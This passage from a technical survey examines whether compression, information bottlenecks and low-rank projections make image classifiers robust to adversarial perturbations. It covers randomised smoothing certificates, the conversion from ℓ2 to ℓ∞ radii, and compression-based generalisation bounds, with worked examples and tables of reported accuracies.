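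Suppose the top-left pixel is exactly black in every photograph of two equally common classes. One network outputs the correct class regardless of that pixel's colour. Another outputs the correct class when the pixel is black and the wrong class otherwise. On real photographs, both representations carry exactly one bit about the image, which is the label. Both are therefore optimal under the information bottleneck objective, yet an attacker can defeat the second network by brightening one pixel by one intensity level.

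Mutual information also does not depend on the distance between inputs. Scrambling the pixel values with any reversible code leaves $I(X;Z)$ unchanged, but it can change which images lie within a perturbation budget of each other.

Fischer's intuition was that compression might still help if the representation scales each feature by how well it predicts the label. An attacker would then have to change a poorly predictive feature a great deal to have any effect. This scaling doesn't protect features that predict the label well but are easy to alter, such as some faint textures.

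Korshunova and colleagues found that a VIB classifier could be vulnerable to attack even when the best compressed representation was also the more robust one. Their test problem had two numerical inputs. The first ranged from −10 to 10, and its sign always matched the label. The second ranged from −1 to 1, and its sign matched the label 90% of the time. A classifier needs only the sign of the first input, and flipping that sign usually takes a large change. VIB still relied partly on the second input, so shifting that input by 1 was an effective attack. They could not say why, but suggested that the approximations in the loss or the training procedure might be responsible.

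One remedy is to penalise sensitivity directly. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes a variant that adds a penalty on Fisher information, which here measures how sharply the distribution of $Z$ changes with the input. This penalty reduces sensitivity only to very small input changes, while adversarial training covers larger ones.

### Recent defences with and without adversarial training

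Recent bottleneck methods with good results under AutoAttack use adversarial training. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi et al., 2026) extends IBD, a 2023 method that trains a small network on adversarial images to imitate a larger, already robust network (the teacher). The extension adds a second teacher, trained only on unaltered images. The paper compares methods with and without a bottleneck.

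| Method | Bottleneck | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | 47.76% | 25.48% |
| TRADES | No | 49.75% | 24.94% |
| InfoAT | Yes | 49.78% | 25.52% |
| RSLAD (imitates a robust network) | No | 51.49% | 28.39% |
| IBD (imitates a robust network) | Yes | 51.78% | 29.04% |
| IBD with a second teacher | Yes | 51.89% | 28.79% |

Methods that train a network to imitate a robust one achieve most of the improvement over plain adversarial training, whether or not they have a bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, information bottleneck distillation (IBD) beats RSLAD, an imitation method without a bottleneck, by 0.29 points, but slightly changing one of IBD's settings moved its score by 0.31. IBD's compression term is only loosely related to compression, because it penalises differences between the two networks' internal features and does not directly limit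 how much the smaller, imitating network retains about the image.

Other researchers still report robustness gains from bottlenecks without adversarial training. *IB-RAR* (2023) tests its regulariser with and without adversarial training and claims an improvement in both cases. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) mainly addresses incorrect training labels, but also claims better results than its baselines under adversarial attack.

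Research on privacy provides a test of compression alone. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied defences against attackers who reconstruct training photographs from a face-recognition network. One defence, MID, penalises the mutual information between the input and the representation. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, MID networks had 0.0% to 0.4% accuracy. The undefended networks had 0.0%, so Torp and colleagues also tried budgets smaller than one brightness step (1/255, or about 0.004).

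| Dataset and network | Budget 0.0005, no defence | Budget 0.0005, MID | Budget 0.0025, no defence | Budget 0.0025, MID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 89.9% | 77.0% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 89.6% | 82.5% | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 67.5% | 54.2% | 5.0% | 13.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 74.6% | 45.2% | 8.4% | 16.8% |

MID did worse than no defence at the smaller budget on all four networks. At the larger budget, it did worse on FaceScrub but better on CelebA. Its accuracy on CelebA with ResNet-18 fell from 73.7% to 46.4% even at a budget of 0.00001, about 1/400 of a brightness step. Such a tiny change should hardly matter, so random noise inside the network may have caused some of the errors. AutoAttack makes repeated attempts, which give the noise more chances to cause an error.

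Torp and colleagues concluded that MID and similar defences protect privacy by making networks rely on features that are predictive but easy to perturb, which would mean that adding a bottleneck can make a network more vulnerable. But MID is an imperfect test of compression, because a separate measure of dependence on the input barely changed in most of the layers they examined on FaceScrub.

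## Certified robustness from low-rank projections

Researchers have so far evaluated every compression defence by attacking it, and a better attack could always lower the measured robustness. A certificate avoids this problem. Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for networks of any size, and Awasthi, Jain, Rawat and Vijayaraghavan combined it with low-rank projection in 2020.

### Voting over noisy copies

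A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network $f$, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the leading class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class wins more than $p_B$, no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

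$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

changes the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies a horse and the rest a deer. The certified radius is then $R = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. A perturbation δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original copies a horse, the one that loses the most horse votes after the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of 0.64 from the image. A shift of 0.64 centres the copies on this boundary and ties the vote, so any shorter shift leaves horse in the lead for this classifier, and therefore for the network too.

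Nobody can compute a deep network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They replaced $p_A$ with a lower estimate, cautious enough that the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1%, and abstained when the estimate was one half or less. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same class, the estimate of $p_A$ is only about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.8σ. Large radii therefore need strong noise, which also makes the image harder for the network to classify.

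### Why an adaptive attack cannot break a certificate

The theorem covers every perturbation shorter than $R$ and makes no assumption about $f$. No adversarial example exists within that radius, even for an attacker who knows the weights, the projection and the noise level and has unlimited computing time. Masked gradients cannot inflate the result, because certification relies on vote counts instead of gradients. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. It is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

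The guarantee applies only to the stated norm and radius, and it concerns the true majority, which a deployed system has to estimate by sampling. The defender must draw fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict. Cohen and colleagues also note that a perturbation slightly shorter than $R$ can make the vote nearly even, so the system will often abstain. That may matter in a car, where abstaining is also a failure.

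Attacks are still useful for training. Salman, Yang and colleagues (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, 2019) built an attack that averages the network's class probabilities over noisy copies of the input before computing the loss, then trained networks on the resulting adversarial examples. The table shows the certified accuracy of the best network at each radius on CIFAR-10.

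| ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 22% | 10% |
| Salman and colleagues | 73% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| Salman and colleagues, with pre-training and extra unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 25% |

The certified accuracies of Salman and colleagues' networks were higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' networks under the new attack. A weak attack would have overstated the older networks' robustness, so it cannot explain the improvement.

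### Noise within a subspace

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, used low rank to allow stronger noise while keeping images recognisable. Noise with standard deviation σ in $n$ directions has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If images lie close to a subspace of $r$ dimensions, the defender can project them onto it and add noise only there, which reduces the length to about $\sigma\sqrt{r}$. The defender can then raise σ by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n/r}$ without making the noise longer than it was originally.

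Let Π be the matrix that projects onto the subspace. Adding noise within the subspace after projecting the image has the same effect as adding ordinary noise δ to the whole image and projecting the sum:

$$g_\Pi(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(\Pi(x+\delta)) = y\big).$$

The projection is therefore an extra first layer of the network, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies unchanged. Unlike the matrix in Sanyal and colleagues' low-rank regulariser, Π stays in place at test time. The projection does not shrink perturbations inside the subspace, so the noise has to protect against them.

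For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Awasthi and colleagues computed the principal components of each colour channel separately and kept the top 200 of 1,024, for 600 of 3,072 dimensions overall. They trained a ResNet-32 by Salman and colleagues' method, with the projection Π applied before the network. At each training step, they ran ten steps of PGD against the projected, smoothed classifier, using four noise samples to approximate the average over the noise. They compared this network with the same architecture trained without a projection.

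In theory, σ could grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1024/200} = 2.26$, but Awasthi and colleagues got the best results with half of that, a factor of 1.13. At the highest noise level they tested, σ therefore rose from 0.5 to about 0.57. The noise vector reaching the network was half as long as in the baseline. For the same split of votes, the certified radius grew by 13%, so any larger gain had to come from the network classifying the less noisy images more consistently.

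With certified accuracy of at least 35% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the baseline network classified about 50% of unaltered images correctly, and the projected network about 65%. The projected network also had higher certified accuracy over a wide range of radii on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the baseline was better at very small radii because the projection discards some detail.

Low rank provides a real benefit here, and no later attack can remove it because the robustness is certified. The benefit is mainly a better trade-off rather than a higher maximum certified accuracy, since Salman and colleagues had already certified 38% at radius 1.0 with a larger network. Awasthi and colleagues also gave the baseline one noise level for each training budget but tried several for their own method, so tuning may account for part of the difference.

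### Perturbations outside the subspace

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, extended the certificate to changes at right angles to the subspace, which the projection removes. Their certified region is

$$\{\delta : \|\Pi\delta\|_2 \le R\},$$

which is a cylinder instead of a ball. Its cross-section inside the subspace has radius $R$, and it extends without limit in all the other directions, apart from the limits on pixel values.

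On CIFAR-10, using 450 principal components, the median volume of the certified region was $10^{-3175}$ with the projection and $10^{-4377}$ with ordinary smoothing. The projection reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87.8% to 85.8%. Volume grows extremely fast with radius in 3,072 dimensions, so a ball only about 2.5 times as wide would show the same increase of 1,202 orders of magnitude.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can choose to put the whole perturbation inside the subspace, where the limit is still $R$. Pfrommer and colleagues found that $R$ was similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing. The certified region's extra volume protects only against perturbations that lie at least partly outside the subspace.

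Pfrommer and colleagues fooled an unprojected network by perturbing only the minor components of CIFAR-10, which together account for 1% of the variation between images. Their attack needed roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget of ordinary PGD to succeed about as often. Projection provably removes this weakness, but it leaves the attacker some of the most useful directions, since PGD succeeded with the smaller budget by also using the major components.

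### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

Gaussian smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates, but the main benchmark limits the change to each pixel. A perturbation that changes each of 3,072 values by at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072} = 55.4\,\varepsilon$. Without a projection, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255.

Salman and colleagues used this conversion to certify 68.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The standard budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, at which their certified accuracy was about 24%. The best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at that budget. The 24% and 73.71% figures come from different networks, but they illustrate how far certified accuracy falls below accuracy measured under attack.

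Awasthi and colleagues showed that a projection can reduce the divisor. Let $z$ be a perturbation with no entry larger than ε. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so

$$f(\Pi(x+z)) = f(\Pi(x+\Pi z)).$$

The classifier therefore gives the same answer for the perturbation $z$ as for its projection Πz, and only the length of Πz matters. The ∞→2 norm of Π measures the worst case:

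$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2} = \max_{\|z\|_\infty\le1}\|\Pi z\|_2.$$

The length of Πz is at most ε times this norm. If the classifier has a certified ℓ2 radius $R$, its prediction cannot change as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{R}{\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}}.$$

With $R = 0.5$ and a norm of 20, the ℓ∞ radius would be 0.025, or 6.4/255, nearly three times the radius without a projection.

The rank $r$ limits how small the norm can be. If each entry of $z$ is +1 or −1 at random, the squared length of Πz averages exactly $r$, so at least one choice of signs gives a length of $\sqrt{r}$ or more. A norm of 20 therefore requires a subspace of at most 400 dimensions. With the 600 dimensions that Awasthi and colleagues used, the norm is at least about 24.5.

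Low rank does not guarantee a small norm, however. The subspace may contain the constant image, in which every value is the same. If $z$ raises every value by ε, the projection then leaves it unchanged, with length $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$. The norm is therefore 55.4 even if the subspace has only one dimension, and the projection is no improvement over the plain conversion.

Photographs differ greatly in overall brightness, so a subspace chosen to reconstruct them well will almost certainly come close to containing the uniform image. Removing the average brightness first would not help much, because the leading principal components of photographs resemble cosine waves, and a cosine wave running across all three channels still gives a norm of about $0.9\sqrt{3072}$, or 50. The norm is small only when every vector in the subspace concentrates its length in a few entries, and smooth images spread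 theirs over thousands.

### Which perturbations the certificate covers

Awasthi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing the coordinates. They claim in their abstract better guarantees against ℓ∞ perturbations "in those representations", which in their image experiments are the discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients that JPEG uses. The inequality above also holds for pixels, but the reported ℓ∞ results cover perturbations that change each DCT coefficient by at most a stated amount.

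The transform is a rotation, so it preserves ℓ2 lengths, and an ℓ2 certificate for the pixels also holds for the coefficients. But it changes which vectors are concentrated in a few coordinates. For example, a constant colour channel, spread over 1,024 pixels, becomes a single coefficient. Awasthi and colleagues looked for a subspace that had concentrated directions and still allowed accurate reconstruction, using ordinary principal components for some dimensions and sparse ones for the others.

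They then had to compute the norm, which is a hard problem because the worst perturbation could be any of $2^{3072}$ patterns of signs. An ordinary search might miss the worst pattern and report a norm that is too small, which would make the certificate invalid. They therefore computed an upper bound. Choose positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to $n$, and find the smallest λ for which

$$\|\Pi z\|_2^2 \le \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$$

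for every $z$. If no entry of $z$ exceeds 1 in size, the right-hand side is at most λn, so the norm is at most $\sqrt{\lambda n}$. Equal weights give λ = 1 and the familiar $\sqrt{n}$. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the bound, and every bound it computes along the way is valid. On random matrices with 4,000 rows, it took about six minutes, compared with 58 for a commercial solver.

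For CIFAR-10, the bounds for the red, green and blue channels were 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39. The bound for the whole image, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, was 30.22, compared with 29.97 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same if each coefficient changes by up to 0.5/30.22 = 0.0165, compared with 0.009 without a projection. Awasthi and colleagues reported significantly higher certified accuracy than the baseline for perturbations of this kind on both datasets.

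This guarantee is much weaker against an attacker with a pixel budget. Raising every pixel by ε changes the constant coefficient of each 32 × 32 channel by 32ε. At the standard budget of 8/255, that is a change of about 1.0, or about 60 times the certified 0.0165. Pixel changes would have to stay below 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step, to ensure that no coefficient changes by more than 0.0165. Direct conversion of the ℓ2 certificate already guarantees robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.009 for the same classifier, so the DCT certificate does not help against the usual ℓ∞ attacker.

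Awasthi and colleagues argued that limiting changes to DCT coefficients is desirable because the limit reflects what people notice. When they made large changes to a few coefficients of CIFAR-10 images, the images looked visibly different even though the overall pixel perturbation was small. This is a good reason to limit coefficients as well as pixels, as they suggest, but it does not justify dropping the pixel limit, because a slight brightening of the whole image is hard to see and lies far outside the certified set.

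### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent leading methods have improved certified accuracy without low-rank projection. Many smoothing methods now run each noisy image through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The denoiser serves a similar purpose to Awasthi and colleagues' projection, but it can adapt to each image instead of using one fixed subspace. The smoothing theorem treats the denoiser as part of $f$, so the defender can certify the whole system without differentiating through it, which is the main difficulty in testing diffusion purification.

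*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses such a denoiser and also chooses the noise level σ separately for each image, because weak noise gives high accuracy at small radii but large radii need strong noise. A second smoothed classifier selects σ. The certificate extends only as far as both the selected σ and the predicted class are guaranteed to stay the same. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with image-dependent noise by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0.

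*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes falling accuracy at larger radii to errors that denoisers introduce when they misestimate the noise, and trains the classifier to handle the resulting images. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

Other high figures are not directly comparable because they use a different norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 83.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 on a small embedded computer, but the radius is measured in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ1 radius of 0.5 allows far fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so this result does not show an improvement on the 63% that Salman and colleagues certified in ℓ2.

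*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) claims the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, both on unaltered images and with certificates, among networks that need no random noise. Its method bounds the Lipschitz constant $K$, the most that a score can change per unit of change in the input. If the correct class leads by a margin $m$ and $K$ also bounds how fast that margin can change, no perturbation shorter than $m/K$ can change the prediction. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound on $K$, but often one that is far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

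Hu and colleagues keep the bound tight by using orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. These matrices have full rank and preserve every distance. A low-rank projection also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it removes some differences between images, including some that might have helped to separate the classes.

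## Compression bounds on generalisation and what they say about attacks

A certificate protects an individual image from an attacker, whereas another group of theorems uses compression to bound a network's generalisation error. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines this error as the difference between the network's average loss on the training images and its expected loss on new images from the same source. The theorems give good support to the claim that compressed networks generalise better, but they are much less relevant to attacks.

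### Counting classifiers

If someone fixes a classifier before seeing any of the $m$ training images, its training error is an average of $m$ independent yes-or-no results, and the expected value of that average is the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by $\tau$ or more is at most $e^{-2m\tau^2}$. With 50,000 images and $\tau = 0.01$, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

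Training breaks the assumption, because it picks a classifier that did well on those particular images. The remedy is to cover every classifier that training could have picked. If there are $N$ of them, the probability that at least one exceeds its training error by τ is at most $N$ times as large. Setting $Ne^{-2m\tau^2}$ equal to δ gives a bound that holds for all $N$ at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

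$$\mathrm{err} \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ is the error on the training images and err the error on new ones.

A network with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each can take $N = 2^{8000}$ forms, so $\ln N$ is about 5,545. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, its test error exceeds its training error by at most 0.236. With 100 such parameters, the limit is 0.075. For a network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each, the limit is 47, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only for networks that take very few bits to describe.

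### The same bound for robust error

The proof works for any yes-or-no definition of error, including one that counts an image as an error whenever some perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it. Robust test error therefore exceeds robust training error by at most 0.236. The proof appears in Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, which calls the extension to attacks trivial.

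The bound limits only the gap between training and test error. If an attacker can fool this 1,000-parameter network on every training image, its robust training error is 100%. The bound then allows a robust test error of up to 124%, so the network satisfies it however badly it does on new images. The same network may classify 95% of unaltered images correctly, in which case compression explains why its ordinary accuracy carries over to new images.

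The gap still matters for a network that resists attacks on its training images, as an adversarially trained one might. But the bound then requires the true robust training error, and an attack finds only part of that error. If a developer substitutes the error under PGD, the bound applies only to the error under PGD on new images. A network that masks its gradients on training images will probably mask them on test images too, so a good generalisation bound would correctly predict the same inflated accuracy.

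Learning theorists also use "robustness" for a property that leads to a generalisation bound. As Jakubovitz and colleagues describe it, the possible examples can be divided into a limited number of regions so that a new example has nearly the same loss as any training example in its region. A compression defence would need the converse, that a network which generalises well is also robust, and the 1,000-parameter network is a counterexample.

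### Compressing a trained network

Real networks have too many parameters for the elementary bound, but a trained network may behave almost like a much simpler one. This is the idea of Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They call a network $f$ compressible at margin γ on a training set $S$ if some network $g$ from a simpler class satisfies

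$$|f(x)[y] - g(x)[y]| \le \gamma$$

for every image $x$ in $S$ and every class $y$, where $f(x)[y]$ is the score that $f$ gives to class $y$. If $g$ has $q$ parameters and each can take $r$ values, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{err}(g) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{m}}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the share of training images on which the correct class does not outscore every other class by more than γ. The margin allows for compression error, because if $f$ classifies an image correctly by a wide enough margin, $g$ also classifies it correctly. The second term is the elementary bound applied to the $r^q$ possible versions of $g$.

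One way to find $g$ is to delete the small singular values of every weight matrix. Proving that the scores barely change then requires assuming that every later layer stretches the resulting error as much as it can. The bound therefore includes the product of all the layers' operator norms, which is enormous. Arora and colleagues compared earlier bounds of this kind on VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The best gave a complexity of about $10^{15}$, far above even a crude estimate based on the number of parameters.

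### Noise stability and the layer cushion

Real networks amplify errors much less than this. Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise, with a norm 10% of the input's, to the input of one layer of VGG-19 and found that its relative size shrank rapidly with each later layer. If noise fades like this, the network can be compressed much more aggressively, provided that the compression error resembles noise.

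Their algorithm ensures this by compressing each weight matrix with random matrices. It draws $k$ random matrices with entries of +1 and −1 and, for each one, records the sum of its entry-by-entry products with the weight matrix. It then rebuilds an approximate weight matrix from these $k$ sums. The random matrices do not depend on the training images, so only the $k$ sums count as parameters.

The size of $k$ depends mainly on the layer cushion. If $A$ is a layer's weight matrix and $a$ its input, the cushion is the largest number μ for which

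$$\mu\,\|A\|_F\,\|a\| \le \|Aa\|$$

holds for every training image. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and it determines how much the layer amplifies random noise. The right-hand side is the length of the actual signal after the layer. A large cushion therefore means that the layer amplifies the representations of real images much more than it amplifies noise. This happens when the representations line up with the directions that $A$ stretches most.

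The full bound also uses the cushion between each layer and later ones. It sums $1/(\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2)$ over the layers, where $\mu_i$ is the cushion of layer $i$ and $\mu_{i\to}$ is the smallest cushion from that layer onwards. Arora and colleagues used this sum to estimate the effective number of parameters in each layer of VGG-19, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth.

| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters |
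|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The later layers, which contain most of the parameters, compress to between 1% and 3% of their size. Some early layers do not compress at all by this measure.

The cushion also reflects whether a network has learned anything general. Arora and colleagues trained one AlexNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and another on the same images with shuffled labels. Both fitted their training labels perfectly, but the first reached 77.22% validation accuracy and the second 9.86%, about the same as guessing. The network trained on the correct labels had clearly larger cushions.

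### Bounds for the original network and for larger problems

Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem covers only the compressed network $g$. The original network gives similar scores to $g$ on the training images, but the theorem does not guarantee that the two agree on new ones. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to the original network. In the simplest version of the argument, the random compression must preserve the scores on any given image, new or old, except with probability at most $1/m$. The two networks then agree on almost all new images, so a bound for the compressed network gives a bound for the original. Cushions vary from image to image, so the full version defines them separately for each image and needs a more careful argument.

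The new bound is also tighter. If every training image has a margin above γ, it shrinks in proportion to Δ, which is roughly the compressed size divided by the number of training images, while the older bound shrinks only with the square root of Δ. Ignoring constants, a Δ of 0.04 gives a bound of 0.04 instead of 0.2.

Neither result gives a useful numerical bound for a large practical network. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) produced the first such bound for ImageNet in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They trained MobileNet, a compact classifier, removed 67% of its parameters and restricted the rest to a few distinct values. This reduced the network from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. Adding a little random noise to the remaining weights barely affected accuracy, so some of the detail in their exact values was irrelevant. Discounting that detail reduced the effective size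 to 350 KiB.

Even so, the elementary formula would give no useful bound. With 350 KiB and 1.2 million training images, it allows a gap of 0.91 between training and test error, and the network already misclassified 35% of its training images, so the bound exceeds 100%. Zhou and colleagues used a sharper inequality and proved with 95% confidence that the test error is below 96.5%. This is better than the 99.9% error expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but far above the pruned network's measured error of 40%. Strictly, the guarantee applies to a network that adds fresh noise to its compressed weights before each prediction.

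Low rank also reduces the number of parameters needed to describe a weight matrix. Training by gradient descent tends to give deep networks weights of approximately low rank, and *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) derives bounds that use this. For a network with $D$ layers of width $W$ and weight matrices of rank $r$, the number of training images needed grows like $WrD^2$, up to logarithms, compared with $W^2D^2$ when one counts every weight. At a width of 1,000 and a rank of 10, this reduces the number by a factor of about 100. For matrices of only approximately low rank, the proof splits the singular values at a threshold, counting parameters for those above it and using the small size of those below.

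When the rank is exactly low, this bound depends on the number of directions each layer uses, but only logarithmically on the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches those directions. Two networks of the same rank can therefore have almost the same bound even if one is far more sensitive to a chosen perturbation.

### Random noise and chosen noise

The layer cushion measures a response to disturbances, as a test of robustness to attacks would. However, these disturbances are random noise, whereas an attacker chooses them deliberately. Sanyal and colleagues found that their low-rank regulariser raised the cushion, but this result alone does not show that the regulariser protects against attacks.

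Suppose two layers each have 100 inputs and 100 outputs. In the first, all the singular values are 1. In the second, one singular value is 10 and the other 99 are 1, and the image's representation lies along the direction with singular value 10. In both cases, the representation has length 1, and so does the disturbance added to it.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal after the layer | 1 | 10 |
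| Random disturbance after the layer (typical) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Worst disturbance after the layer | 1 | 10 |
| Layer cushion | 0.10 | 0.71 |

A random disturbance spreads evenly over all 100 directions, so only a hundredth of its squared length falls on the strong one. In the second layer it drops from 100% of the signal to 14%. If an attacker can place the whole disturbance in the strong direction, it stays at 100% of the signal, as in the first layer, so the sevenfold rise in the cushion does not change the worst case.

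If a layer has $n$ inputs and a cushion of μ, it amplifies the worst disturbance at least $\mu\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a typical random one. A larger cushion raises this minimum ratio, making tests with noise a poorer guide to the effect of an attack. When Arora and colleagues consider how a disturbance changes which neurons are active, they first derive a guarantee that covers disturbances aligned with the weights. They then obtain a better guarantee by assuming that compression error behaves like Gaussian noise. That assumption is reasonable for the output of their random algorithm but not for an attack.

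With randomised smoothing, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used a majority vote over noisy copies of an input to guarantee robustness to perturbations chosen by an attacker. This does not contradict the point above, because the guarantee covers the vote and not the underlying network, and the perturbations are much smaller than the noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, while a 90% vote guarantees robustness only to perturbations shorter than 0.64.

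### Sparse weights and adversarial risk

Balda and colleagues applied the compression approach directly to attacks. They had reason to think that robustness might generalise poorly, citing a result by Schmidt and co-authors that learning from $n$-dimensional Gaussian data takes $\sqrt{n}$ times as many training examples when there is an attacker.

Their starting point is a linear classifier for two classes, with weights $w$ and inputs whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker's best move is to shift every entry by ε in the harmful direction. An image that the classifier gets right by $|w\cdot x|$ then keeps a margin of

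$$|w\cdot x| - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A compressed classifier has to preserve both terms. Random projection, the basis of Arora and colleagues' method, preserves the first but in general not the second.

Deleting small weights preserves both, provided that the deleted weights add up to little. Balda and colleagues therefore assume that $w$ has low effective sparsity, which they define as the smallest $s$ such that

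$$\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{|w_i|}\Big)^2 \le s\sum_i|w_i|.$$

If 100 weights are all equal, $s$ is 100. If two weights equal 1 and the other 98 equal 0.0001, $s$ is about 4.4, although none of the weights is zero. If the classifier keeps a margin of $\gamma$ on the training images under attack, the gap between robust training error and robust test error is of order $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)s/(\gamma m)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the same margin under attack, an attack budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ increases the number of training images $m$ needed for a given gap by only 20%.

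For a network with $D$ layers, Balda and colleagues assume two kinds of sparsity in every layer $j$. Each neuron's incoming weights have effective sparsity at most $s_j$, and the total absolute weight in the layer is at most $t_j$ times that of its largest neuron. They also rescale the network so that the incoming weights of the largest neuron in each layer add up to 1 in absolute value. No layer can then enlarge the greatest change in any of its inputs. If γ is more than four times ε, the compressed network $\hat f$ satisfies

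$$\mathrm{err}^{\varepsilon}(\hat f) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}^{\varepsilon}_{\gamma}(f) + \tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\;\frac{1+\gamma/2-\varepsilon}{\gamma/2-2\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sqrt{s_jt_j}\right)$$

with high probability. The superscript ε means that the errors are under attack, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

Sparsity enters only through the last sum. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 500 neurons, $\sqrt{s_jt_j}$ is about 715 if all the weights are equal, but about 32 if $s_j$ is 20 and $t_j$ is 50, and the gap shrinks accordingly. The robust training error, the first term on the right, depends on whether the network keeps a margin of γ under attack, not on $s_j$ or $t_j$.

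The rescaling makes that margin hard to achieve because it divides the scores by the product of the layers' original norms. Three layers with norms of 10 would reduce every margin a thousandfold. Balda and colleagues tested a budget of 0.2 on MNIST, for which the theorem requires γ to be above 0.8. After rescaling, no score can exceed 1, so probably very few images would qualify and the first term would be close to 100%. The theorem identifies which quantities matter but does not provide a usable guarantee for that network.

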